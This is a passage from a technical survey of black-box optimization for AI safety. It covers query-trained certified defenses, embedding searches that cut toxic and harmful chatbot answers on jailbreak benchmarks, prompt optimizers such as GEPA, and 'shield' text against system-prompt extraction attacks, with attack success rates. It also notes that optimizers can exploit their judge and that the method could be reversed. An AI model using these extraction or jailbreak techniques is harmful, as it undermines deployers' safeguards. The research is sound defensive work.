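This helps to explain how MeZO, which tunes language models by adding noise to their weights, can work with billions of variables. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*. They accept that a zeroth-order estimate is nearly at right angles to the true gradient when there are many weights, but they look at how each training step changes the model's outputs. The error in that change depends mainly on the number of random directions and the number of outputs, not on the number of weights. They tested this on a small image network with 29,624 weights. With 125 directions, zeroth-order training on a handwritten 4 closely matched true-gradient training in how it changed the network's response to a 9. The match remained poor for digits less similar to a 4, such as 0 and 1.

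An outsider can also make the problem smaller by fixing a starting point x₀ and a matrix A with k columns, setting x = x₀ + Az, and searching over the k numbers in z instead of all d inputs. The ratio of squared error to squared gradient then falls from d/q to k/q. With k = 200, the outsider can query along every coordinate of z and get a nearly exact gradient of the restricted problem. However, the search can only reach points of the form x₀ + Az. If none of them is good, a more accurate gradient only speeds up the search for the best of them.

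### A defense trained through queries

The image defense by Zhang and colleagues tested this trade-off on a closed model. Its guarantee came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, it will provably also win for every image within a certain distance, called the certified radius. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. On a 3,072-value image, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of a little over two brightness levels out of 255 in every value, or larger changes in fewer values.

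Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the researchers put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. They trained the denoiser to restore the original image, which takes no queries, and to get the classifier to give the restored image the same label as the original. The second goal requires a gradient through the classifier.

The researchers owned the denoiser and could run backpropagation through it, so they needed a zeroth-order estimate only of how the classifier's loss changed with the image it received. The chain rule then gave them the gradient for the denoiser's weights. This cut d from the number of weights in the denoiser to the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which was still too many. With 192 random directions, the system certified only 5.06% of test images at radius 0.5, and its standard accuracy, the share of images classified correctly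 with no certified margin required, was 44.81%.

The researchers first trained the autoencoder to reproduce images, using ordinary gradients and no queries. They then froze its decoder, which turned the autoencoder's code back into a picture for the classifier, and treated it as part of the closed model. This cut d again, so they had to estimate a gradient for only the 192 numbers in the code. With 192 queries and one baseline query, they could test every number separately, which raised the certified share to 35.50% and standard accuracy to 72.23%.

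The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the ratio d/q, and with training on exact gradients from an open classifier.

| Training method | Directions q | Ratio d/q | Standard accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder, random directions | 20 | 154 | 19.50% | 0.60% |
| No autoencoder, random directions | 192 | 16 | 44.81% | 5.06% |
| Autoencoder, random directions | 20 | 9.6 | 42.72% | 17.85% |
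| Autoencoder, random directions | 192 | 1 | 63.13% | 27.84% |
| Autoencoder, each coordinate | 192 | No random-direction error | 72.23% | 35.50% |
| No autoencoder, exact gradients | – | – | 71.80% | 30.22% |
| Autoencoder, exact gradients | – | – | 75.97% | 38.50% |

The certified share rises steadily as d/q falls. Most of the improvement came from the smaller dimension, since the autoencoder raised the share from 5.06% to 27.84% with the same 192 random directions. Some of this gain is unrelated to gradient estimates, because the autoencoder also smooths the picture and helped even with exact gradients. With the autoencoder in place, using queries instead of exact gradients lowered certified accuracy by only three points.

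Compression lowered accuracy on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the autoencoder compressed 150,528 values into 1,152. The query-trained defense reached a standard accuracy of 63.60%, against 89.33% for a denoiser trained with exact gradients and no autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder to the exact-gradient version lowered its accuracy to 71.07%, so about 18 of the 26 points lost came from compression and about 7 from the lack of gradients.

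In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used the defense to protect a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. The defense cut the typical error under a moderate attack from 0.493 to 0.217, but raised the error without an attack from 0.112 to 0.141.

### Nearly six billion queries

The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 images, and the main training run passed through it 600 times. At 193 queries per image per pass, that comes to

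50,000 × 193 × 600 ≈ 5.8 billion queries.

This estimate is based on the training set-up and assumes one noisy copy of each image per pass. The researchers could make so many queries because they ran the classifier on their own graphics processor. Each pass took about 29 minutes, so the full run would have taken about 12 days. With the exact-gradient denoiser, a pass took about one minute.

Even at a hundredth of a cent per query, the training would cost about $580,000 on a paid API. At 100 queries a second, it would take 22 months, and the provider might well retire the model before training finished. By comparison, the pharmacy's search over system prompts took 8,000 queries. The defense would also keep using extra queries after training, because it classifies many noisy copies of every picture.

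Besides cost, the need for precise numerical scores is an obstacle to doing the same with a commercial chatbot. The training loss compares probabilities, so the classifier has to return a probability for each label. If it returned only the winning label, most tiny changes would leave the answer the same and the estimated slope would be zero. The classifier's scores were also exact and repeatable, which allowed the researchers to use a step of 0.005. With that step and one-sided differences, an error of 0.01 in each score could shift a slope by 4. A chatbot that accepts photographs of medicine labels has a suitable numerical input, but a judge's scores for its sampled answers would be far too noisy for such small steps.

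### Newer ways to reduce the error

Some work from 2025 and 2026 improves the estimate using scores alone. Ma and Huang removed its bias. They measure a slope at an ordinary step size, then add a correction based on the difference between slopes at two other, randomly chosen step sizes. Dividing each correction by its probability of being chosen makes the estimate correct on average. Versions that use two to four scores can match the variance of the usual two-query estimate, but a one-score version can have infinite variance. Their analysis assumes exact scores, and they warn that smaller steps amplify any noise in the scores. A deployer who scores sampled answers would probably gain little, because noise is usually a bigger problem than bias.

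*Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation* (Farzin, Pun and colleagues, 2026) replaces random directions with a fixed set spaced evenly over a sphere. The two directions in the worked example, together with their opposites, form a simple set of this kind. A fixed set removes the variance caused by random choice, and the method outperformed those using random directions in numerical experiments. Determining all d entries of an arbitrary gradient still takes at least d directions, so the method still needs many queries when the dimension is large.

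*ZIVR* (2026) reuses old measurements by keeping a running estimate of the gradient and using new queries to correct it. The variance stays small as long as the running estimate stays close to the true gradient. An outsider could do this through an API, but if the provider changed the model without notice, the stored estimate would describe the old model.

A judge may find it easier to say which of two answers is safer than to score each one. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) presents a search method that needs only such comparisons, even when some are wrong. In tests on language models, it remained competitive with MeZO. The zeroth-order methods needed fewer steps on tasks with a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning tasks that can be learned by adjusting fewer numbers. In some cases this held even when the model had more weights. An outsider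 could obtain the comparisons, but the tests adjusted the models' weights.

Other methods depend on access to the weights by design. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a model's weight matrices only within a small, randomly chosen subspace, then adjusts the resulting estimate so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. The method matched MeZO's performance on a film-review classification test with 24.7% as many queries. But each query was a run of the model with newly changed weights, which an API customer cannot request. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) concentrates on the layers with the largest estimated gradients, so it needs access to individual layers. Its variance bound still grows in proportion to d.

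The survey *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026) finds that most of these algorithms reduce variance by using more memory. The extra memory matters to someone training billions of weights on one graphics processor, but an outsider who adjusts a few hundred numbers can easily store every past estimate and is more likely to run short of queries than of memory.

*RoZO* (Song and Li, 2026) trains adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's own weight matrices, although it describes its method as fine-tuning for "Black-Box Large Language Models". For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the resources the method needs scale with the smaller number. A 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned this way scored 71.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 68.2% using MeZO. The method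 avoids backpropagation, but it requires inserting the adapters and changing them between runs, and a text-only API allows neither.

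## Steering a model through its input embeddings

A model converts text into numbers called input embeddings, which can be adjusted in tiny steps, unlike the text itself. Researchers have used gradient-free search on these embeddings to make models classify text better and write fewer harmful answers, without changing the weights. They call the methods "black-box", but the methods need to send embeddings directly to the model, which commercial chat services don't allow.

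### From words to a matrix

vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for an open-source program that runs language models, describes how text enters a model. Each token has an ID number, and the model takes the row with that number from a table it learned during training. That row is the token's embedding. A prompt of T tokens becomes a matrix with T rows and d columns, where d is the length of an embedding. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096, so a ten-token question about ibuprofen becomes 40,960 numbers.

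The rest of the network works only on this matrix, and it can process rows that are not in the table. Slightly changing one number in the matrix slightly changes the later computations, including the scores for the next token. The answer usually stays the same. But if the model is almost equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Sorry", a small shift in the scores can decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that first word.

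To turn a changed matrix back into text, a program replaces each row with the token whose embedding is nearest. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "dose" at (0, 0) and its nearest neighbor "pill" at (10, 0). A row moved from (0, 0) to (1, 2) would still decode as "dose", although the model would receive different numbers. Real embedding tables have roughly 100,000 rows in a thousand or more dimensions, which leaves a lot of empty space around each token.

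### Black-Box Tuning and CMA-ES

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to exploit this in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. They used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks instead of holding conversations. To classify a film review, they added "It was" and a blank after the review, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "bad". They also placed 50 extra embeddings, which did not have to match any words, in front of the review and searched for values that made the model classify a few examples correctly.

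Each RoBERTa-large embedding has 1,024 numbers, so the 50 extra rows contained 51,200. Sun and colleagues restricted the search to a random subspace, x = x₀ + Az, where z has 500 numbers and the starting point x₀ is the embeddings of 50 random tokens. They had reason to expect a good solution in such a small space, because earlier research had reached 90% of RoBERTa's fully tuned performance by adjusting only hundreds of numbers.

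They searched the subspace with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how it works. The method keeps a cloud of likely solutions, described by a center m, an overall size σ and a covariance matrix C, which sets the cloud's shape. Each round, or generation, has five steps:

1. Draw λ candidates at random from the normal distribution with center m and covariance σ²C.
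2. Score the candidates and rank them from best to worst.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, typically the top half, with the most weight on the best.
4. Adjust C so that the cloud stretches along the directions in which the best candidates lay. A single generation gives an unreliable estimate of these directions, so the new C keeps part of the old one.
5. Raise σ if the center has recently been moving in a consistent direction, and lower it if its moves have been cancelling out.

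Take the function f(x, y) = x² + 3y² from the gradient example, with the center at (1, 1), where f is 4. Suppose the four candidates are (0.9, 0.6), (1.2, 0.8), (0.7, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.3). Their scores are 1.89, 3.36, 4.12 and 6.28. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the best two, the new center is (1, 0.67), where f is about 2.33. The best two both had a lower y than the old center, so the next cloud stretches slightly in the y direction.

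CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores. Noise can still put candidates in the wrong order, but CMA-ES doesn't magnify it as a zeroth-order estimate does by dividing a small difference in scores by a small step. Its weakness is the size of the covariance matrix C, which has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n adjustable numbers, or 125,250 for the 500-number subspace and 1.3 billion for all 51,200 numbers.

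Sun and colleagues allowed 8,000 API calls per task, enough for 400 generations of 20 candidates. Each call tested one candidate on the whole training set. The film-review task had 32 training sentences, 16 for each class, so using the full budget meant classifying 256,000 sentences. If a service charged by the sentence, this would cost much more than 8,000 single-sentence calls.

Over seven tasks, none of them about safety, the method averaged 73.01, against 78.88 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and 62.56 for the templates with no search. It scored higher than full fine-tuning on film reviews (89.56 against 85.39) but lower on a task with 14 categories (87.80 against 97.98). Sun and colleagues based their claim to surpass full fine-tuning on a second average, 83.90. For that result, they started the search on three sentence-pair tasks from a prompt already trained on a large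 public set of similar pairs. The fully tuned model did not have that extra training.

"Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service" describes a service that would accept embeddings and return the model's scores for possible words, from which a user can compute probabilities. The paper names GPT-3 as an example of a model sold through an API, but the researchers ran the experiments on their own copy of RoBERTa. The search did significantly worse when it used only the share of correct answers instead of the scores, because a small change to the prompt often left that share the same.

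### Fewer toxic continuations

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses the idea to reduce harmful text. The method adjusts the embeddings of the user's own words instead of adding rows to the prompt. It runs a new search for every prompt while the user waits.

Let X be the prompt's embedding matrix. The search tries to lower the toxicity of the model's continuation, scored from 0 to 1. The scores came from Perspective API, run by Google's Jigsaw unit. The search estimates the gradient g from one-sided differences along random directions, usually eight, and then replaces X with X − ηg/‖g‖. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the same length, η. If X turns too far from its original direction, the search pulls it back to a set limit. The search stops when the toxicity score falls below 0.5 or after ten steps. With eight directions, each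 step requires generating and scoring nine continuations.

The main test used 1,199 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text. The model continued each prompt three times, and the toxic rate was the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for toxicity. For GPT-2 Large, an older model with no safety training, the rate fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The optimization took an average of 3.17 steps, or about 29 continuations, per prompt. Every optimized embedding matrix still decoded to the original prompt.

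The text became somewhat less natural. Saglam and Kalogerias measured this by its perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, which is higher when the model assigns the text lower probability. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53, which means roughly that the larger model gave a typical token a probability of 18% instead of 24%.

The toxic rate makes the method look better than it is, because the search stops at the same 0.5 threshold, scored by the same judge, that defines a toxic continuation. The closest competing method was RAD, which uses a trained reward model to change token probabilities as the model writes. At a similar perplexity of 5.50, RAD had a toxic rate of 0.120, forty times that of the embedding search. The gap is smaller for the average toxicity of each prompt's worst continuation, which was 0.156 for the embedding search and 0.209 for RAD.

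To check whether the search had merely exploited quirks of Perspective, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. On GPT-2 Large, the embedding search averaged 0.114 and RAD 0.121, which reduced the search's lead from 25% under Perspective to 6%. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the search kept a large lead, averaging 0.091 against RAD's 0.237. The unmodified models' continuations were about as toxic under Detoxify as under Perspective, so the search's improvement over them holds under both classifiers. Its advantage over RAD depends more on the model and the classifier.

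Llama 3.1-8B was harder to steer. Its toxic rate fell from 0.617 to 0.060, and the search took nine seconds per prompt on average, compared with one second for RAD. Half the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, but a few difficult ones raised the average.

These tests ran at a temperature of 0.1, so the scores had little noise. At a temperature of 1, the researchers averaged the scores of eight continuations at every point to reduce the noise, so each step took 72 continuations instead of nine. The toxic rate on GPT-2 Large then fell from 0.991 to zero, but perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

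Anyone using the method after 31 December 2026 will need to replace Perspective with another scorer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

### Safer answers from chat models

Toxicity is a fairly easy target for the search because a continuation can be slightly more or less rude. A chat model with safety training tends either to refuse a harmful request or to comply, so its harm score may change too abruptly to guide the search. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested whether the search would still work in this case.

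The highest of the 13 harm-category scores from OpenAI's Moderation API replaced the toxicity score as the objective. If the first answer scored below 0.1, the search did not change the prompt. Otherwise it ran for up to ten steps, each with nine answers and nine calls to the moderation service, and kept the best matrix it found.

The researchers used three test sets. The first contained 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection, disguised by role-play and similar tricks. The second contained 210 harmless requests from the same collection that looked like such attacks. The third was HarmBench, with 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows how many prompts got answers that the moderation service flagged as harmful, before and after the search. The step counts and times are averages for the disguised requests.

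| Model | Disguised requests flagged (of 2,000) | Direct requests flagged (of 400) | Steps | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 2.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 5.7 | 21.1 |

The step counts cover only prompts that needed optimizing. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, only 218 of the 2,000 disguised requests to Llama did, so the average number of steps over ordinary traffic would be much lower. But a customer whose prompt needed optimizing would wait an extra 10 to 30 seconds on hardware like theirs, a machine with two professional graphics cards.

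Three other defenses that leave the weights unchanged were also tested on Llama 3.1-8B. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers. AdaSteer shifts the model's internal activity in directions learned from examples. RESTA adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote. Of the 2,000 disguised requests, 122 still led to flagged answers with SmoothLLM, 85 with AdaSteer and 199 with RESTA. On the direct requests, AdaSteer and RESTA did worse than no defense, with 22 and 25 flagged answers compared with 17.

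The embedding search succeeded with very poor gradient estimates. The disguised requests averaged 142 tokens, or about 582,000 numbers on Llama. With eight random directions, the ratio d/q is about 73,000, so the typical error is about 270 times as long as the gradient. Yet even one direction was enough on this model. The researchers suggest that these prompts lie close to a broad region of safe answers, so almost any roughly downhill step will reach it. A step of length 1.3 changes a typical number by only about 0.002, which helps explain why the text again decoded unchanged.

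If the direction needs so little accuracy, it may matter less than making repeated attempts and using the judge to choose among them. RESTA's result suggests that random noise alone isn't enough, but RESTA doesn't use the moderation service. A fairer comparison would generate the same number of answers from embeddings with random noise added and keep the one with the lowest moderation score. The study has no such control, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from estimating a gradient.

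### What the zeros leave out

In the safety study, the same moderation service guided the search and scored its results. The search continues until that service gives a low score, so a count of zero flagged answers shows that the search usually reached its stopping point, not that a person or a different classifier would find every answer safe. An optimizer that relies on one judge can learn to exploit that judge's errors. The detoxification study included a second judge, but the safety study did not.

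A deployer could also get no flagged answers with a much simpler safeguard: send each answer to the moderation service and replace any flagged answer with a fixed refusal. The embedding search is worth the extra work only if it produces something better than a refusal, such as a safe and useful reply to the harmless part of a question.

The study did not measure usefulness. Saglam and Kalogerias say that the method leaves the substance of safe answers intact. The stopping rule supports this for most harmless requests, because the search never begins if the first answer scores below 0.1. For the others, the evidence is that harm scores did not rise, but needless refusals, evasive answers and nonsense can also score low. Detecting over-refusal would require comparing the answers before and after optimization.

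The answers were also short, ending after 128 tokens. The researchers considered this sufficient because harmful text anywhere in that span would produce a high score. This reasoning does not cover an answer that starts with general cautions and only reaches the dangerous instructions on its second page.

The results for Gemma 3-1B point to a further limit. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that their method "amplifies existing safety alignment" and does not fully replace it. If a model's training has produced few safe responses to a request, there may be none near the original prompt for the search to find. They also suggest that Gemma's shorter embeddings, with 1,152 numbers per token, leave less room to search. GPT-2 Large is some evidence against this second explanation, because it has only 1,280 numbers per token and was easy to steer away from toxic text. But that task was easier and had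 a looser threshold, and five chat models are too few to separate the two explanations.

Reversing the direction of the method's steps could in principle make a model more harmful. The researchers say this failed in earlier experiments because most of the starting answers had low scores, and small random changes gave almost no indication of which direction would increase harm. This is weak reassurance about embedding attacks in general, since anyone with the weights can compute exact gradients instead.

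### Who could use these methods

In the two studies by Saglam and Kalogerias, only the judge was truly closed. They had the models' weights on their own machine, but could not differentiate the score from a remote moderation service. They also treated the model as a black box, replacing its input embeddings but otherwise ignoring its internal computations. They acknowledge that any open-weight model allows its input embeddings to be replaced, but API-only services do not. Black-Box Tuning also requires replacing input embeddings, and it needs the model's scores as well.

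A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic could run an embedding search on its own closed models, but it would have to justify the extra computation, because it can also retrain the weights.

Companies that host open-weight models could offer the method to their customers. vLLM has an optional setting that lets a server accept embeddings in place of text, and NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar setting in its own hosting software. Both are off by default. vLLM warns hosts to enable its setting only for trusted users, because a matrix of the wrong shape may crash the program. NVIDIA lists access to the model's embedding layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a requirement. Customers of a closed model have no such access, so the provider would have to accept embeddings and also either share the embedding layer or convert customers' text into embeddings for them.

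A user who downloads an open-weight model has all the model access the search needs. If the pharmacy moved its chatbot to Llama, it could optimize each customer's question before answering. It would still need a judge that recognizes dangerous doses and gives graded scores instead of a yes or no. The pharmacy could also fine-tune the model with ordinary gradients, which would avoid the extra wait on every difficult question.

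As long as the pharmacy uses a closed model, it can't use the result of a search on an open one, because the optimized embeddings decode to the customer's original words. If the pharmacy sent those words to the closed model, the model would look them up in its own embedding table and get the same input as it would have without the search.

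## Searching for better written instructions

An outsider who can send only text has to search over its wording. A deployer would naturally vary the system prompt, because the search happens once and the result applies to every conversation.

### Small edits with large effects

In a search over embeddings, we can expect a slight change to the input to change the model's scores only slightly. This doesn't necessarily hold for changes in wording, as Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *GEPA* by running their prompt optimizer in reverse to find harmless additions that would lower a model's score. They started from a prompt that told GPT-5 mini to answer a question and write the answer at the end in a set format, and used it on competition mathematics. The search kept both instructions and added trivia, such as the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open.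 Accuracy on 30 problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. Most answers now ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

The score of one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the score of a similar one, so the outsider has to test a candidate to learn its score. There are too many candidates to test them all. If a system prompt has 20 sentences and each could be worded in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ versions, and the pharmacy needs 200 queries to test one.

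### Ways to choose the next wording

Evolutionary methods make new prompts from the best ones so far. A mutation might paraphrase or delete a sentence, and a crossover joins parts of two good prompts. Random edits to text mostly produce nonsense, so recent methods use a language model to write the edits.

Bayesian optimization suits prompts built from a fixed set of parts. Suppose the pharmacy has 20 candidate instructions and 20 sets of worked examples, which makes 400 combinations. The pharmacy tests a few and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a combination whose predicted score is high or very uncertain, and refits the model. MIPROv2, a widely used prompt optimizer, uses this method to search over instructions and examples together.

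Bandit methods determine how many queries to spend on each candidate. The pharmacy could test 16 prompts on ten questions each, keep the best eight and test them on 20 more each, keep four for another 40 each, then keep two for another 80 each. That takes 640 queries, while testing every prompt on all 150 questions would take 2,400. However, a good prompt may be dropped early if it happens to score poorly on its first ten questions.

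The most successful recent methods have a language model write the candidate instructions. *FAPO* (2026) traces the idea through two earlier systems, APE and OPRO. APE had a model propose instructions and score them. OPRO, from 2023, also put past candidates and their scores into the model's prompt so the model could look for a pattern in what had worked. *FAPO*'s optimizer is a team of coding agents that study failures and try new prompts first. They change the settings or the structure of the surrounding software only when new prompts seem insufficient.

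A bare score wastes most of what the pharmacy knows about a failure. "Seven out of ten" doesn't reveal that all three failures involved a child's weight. GEPA, the optimizer by Agrawal and colleagues, passes on the failed conversations and the judge's comments as well. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test cases into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on every case in the selection set.
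2. Choose a parent from the prompts kept so far. Discard any prompt that another one equals or beats on every selection case. Draw one of the rest at random, weighted by the number of cases on which it has the best score or ties for it.
3. Run the parent on a small random batch from the feedback set, and collect a score and written comments for each answer.
4. Show a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and the comments, and have it write a revised prompt.
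5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. If it passes, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out, then take the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps prompts that are mediocre overall but handle some cases that no other prompt handles. In tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this rule improved the average score over four tasks by 12.4 points. Always revising the current best prompt improved it by only 6.1 points, because the search kept reworking one idea after revisions had stopped helping.

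### Two rounds at the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy puts 100 of its 200 test questions in the feedback set and 100 in the selection set, each with equal numbers of risky and harmless questions. Its starting prompt includes the line "Refer questions about a child's dose to the pharmacist." With this prompt, the model gives a dose in answer to four risky questions in the selection set and needlessly refuses five harmless ones, so it handles 91 questions correctly.

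In the first round, the chatbot mishandles three of the ten questions in the batch. It gives a dose to two parents who state the child's weight instead of an age, and it refuses to tell a third customer whether the shop stocks 200 mg ibuprofen. The judge records these details, and the language model then rewrites the line: "Refer any question about how much of a medicine a person should take. Answer questions about stock, price and pack size." With the new prompt, the chatbot mishandles only one of the same ten questions, so the pharmacy tests the prompt on the selection set, where the chatbot handles 95 questions correctly.

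The old prompt stays in the pool because it alone handles two questions about taking tablets with food. The new prompt alone handles six, both handle 89, and neither handles three. Counting ties, the old prompt is best on 94 questions and the new one on 98, so they are almost equally likely to be drawn as the next parent.

Suppose the draw picks the new prompt, and the chatbot fails two of the next ten questions, both from parents who measured medicine in capfuls. The revision adds a rule about household measures. This fixes both failures, but the chatbot now refuses to say how many tablets are in a box or which strengths the shop sells. The score is still eight out of ten, so the pharmacy discards the revision.

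The two rounds have taken 240 queries: 100 to score the starting prompt, 120 for the round that succeeded and 20 for the one that failed. Because the batch is small, a failed round uses few queries, but the comparison is noisy. If a revision and its parent each fail 10% of questions and their failures are independent, the revision still beats its parent on ten questions about a third of the time. The larger test in step 6 filters out many of the revisions that won by chance, though choosing the best of many scores on one selection set also introduces bias.

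### Published costs and gains

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task on Qwen3 8B. A rollout is one run of the whole system, including scoring. Some systems called the model several times per run, so they made more queries than rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts for selection. At most 737 of the rollouts needed to reach its best result were in the batches that the search learned from.

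Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning that adjusted Qwen's weights over 24,000 rollouts. GEPA averaged 54.9 across six tasks, against 48.9 for reinforcement learning and 45.2 for the original system. Reinforcement learning did clearly better on one of the two mathematics tests, scoring 38% against GEPA's 32%.

On GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7. On PUPA, the task closest to safety, the score rose from 78.6 to 94.5. PUPA requires a system to get help from an outside model without passing on a user's private details. Prompts optimized entirely on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, with an average of 62.0 and a PUPA score of 90.1. An outsider may therefore be able to do much of the searching on a cheap open model and save the paid queries for checking the result.

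### Asking which answer is safer

GEPA's batch test uses scores only to decide which of two prompts did better, much as CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its candidates. A judge can also make that choice directly, by reading two answers to the same question and picking the safer one.

Comparing two answers directly helps most when a grading scale has no fixed meaning. Suppose a lenient pharmacist and a strict one both grade answers from 1 to 4, and the strict one grades all the answers from the new prompt. The new prompt will look worse even if it is slightly better. If each pharmacist instead compares an old answer with a new one, leniency affects both answers equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison. People do disagree about such grades. In a study of flattery by chatbots, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured agreement between human graders on a four-point scale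 at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Comparisons can guide a search even if each one is unreliable. If a judge picks the safer answer 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 25 comparisons will favor the safer prompt about 85% of the time, and the majority of 100 will do so about 97% of the time. But the errors of a judge biased toward long lists of warnings aren't independent. It will make the same mistake on every pair, and more pairs will only make the pharmacy more confident in the wrong prompt. Some judges also favor whichever answer comes first, which the pharmacy can check by asking again with the order reversed.

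Counting failures is better than using comparisons when the failure is a plain fact, such as whether the answer contained a dose. Comparisons can show that one prompt is safer than another even when both are dangerous, and they give no failure rate to check against a launch standard. The pharmacy should count the answers that contain a dose and use comparisons for matters of degree, such as how clearly an answer conveys urgency.

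### Protecting a system prompt

Few published studies use this kind of search to make a closed model safer through text alone. The clearest example, *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), addresses a fairly narrow fault. Users can often get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, for instance by asking it to format the prompt as computer code, and the prompt may contain trade secrets or the rules for filtering questions. Jawad and Brunel searched for a "shield", a short text to add to the end of the deployer's prompt, which they otherwise left unchanged.

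They measured the leak in each answer as the share of the prompt's tokens that the answer repeats in the same order. Counting words for simplicity, "Refer dosing questions to the pharmacist" has six. The reply "I refer questions to a pharmacist" repeats four of them in order, so the leak is 0.67. For a shield S tested on a set of attacks, with a leak of rₐ under attack a, the total leakage is

L(S) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β rₐ), with β = 10.

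The score L is a smoothed version of the largest leak. The worst attacks contribute most to the sum, but L still improves a little when a shield weakens the others. With 50 attacks, L ranges from 0.39 if nothing leaks to 1.39 if every attack recovers the whole prompt.

A shield that made the chatbot refuse everything would leak nothing, so the objective also includes usefulness. Jawad and Brunel had GPT-4o write reference answers to ordinary questions. They then compared how closely the chatbot's answers resembled the references with and without the shield. If U is the average ratio, the search minimizes

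L(S) + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U).

At U = 0.88 the penalty is 2, which is more than the whole range of L. Any shield that reduces usefulness by more than a little therefore scores worse than almost any shield that doesn't.

The search resembles OPRO. GPT-4o mini writes five shields, the program scores them and returns the ten best so far with their scores, and GPT-4o mini writes five more. Ten rounds of five shields, with 50 attacks on each, require 2,500 attack queries for each protected prompt, plus the ordinary questions. The search can stop early once U is at least 0.9 and L is below 0.65. The limit on L is not very strict, since one attack could still recover 64% of the prompt if the other 49 recovered nothing.

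For the final test, Jawad and Brunel used attacks that they had not used in the search. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against 30 application-style system prompts. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the answer contained a paraphrase of the whole prompt. The plain instruction told the model not to reveal its prompt. The output filter blocked any answer that contained five consecutive words from the prompt.

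| Attacks | Defense | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 polite requests | None | 54% | 78% | 32% |
| 22 polite requests | Plain instruction | 40% | 47% | 16% |
| 22 polite requests | Shield | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| 59 mixed attacks | None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| 59 mixed attacks | Plain instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| 59 mixed attacks | Output filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
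| 59 mixed attacks | Shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Same 59, asking for a translation | None | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| Same 59, asking for a translation | Output filter | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| Same 59, asking for a translation | Shield | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The text found by search did far better than the obvious handwritten one. The filter beat the shield on GPT-4.1 mini and came close to it on GPT-4o mini. But the filter did much worse on both models when the attacker asked for the prompt in French or Portuguese, because a translation leaves few matching words to block.

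These figures are averages over attacks, however, and an attacker needs only one success. An 8% success rate over 59 attacks is nearly five successes per prompt, so someone who tried the whole list against GPT-5 mini might well extract the prompt. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who searched for attacks that beat the finished shield would be a harder test, and Jawad and Brunel caution that the protection may not carry over to new kinds of attack.

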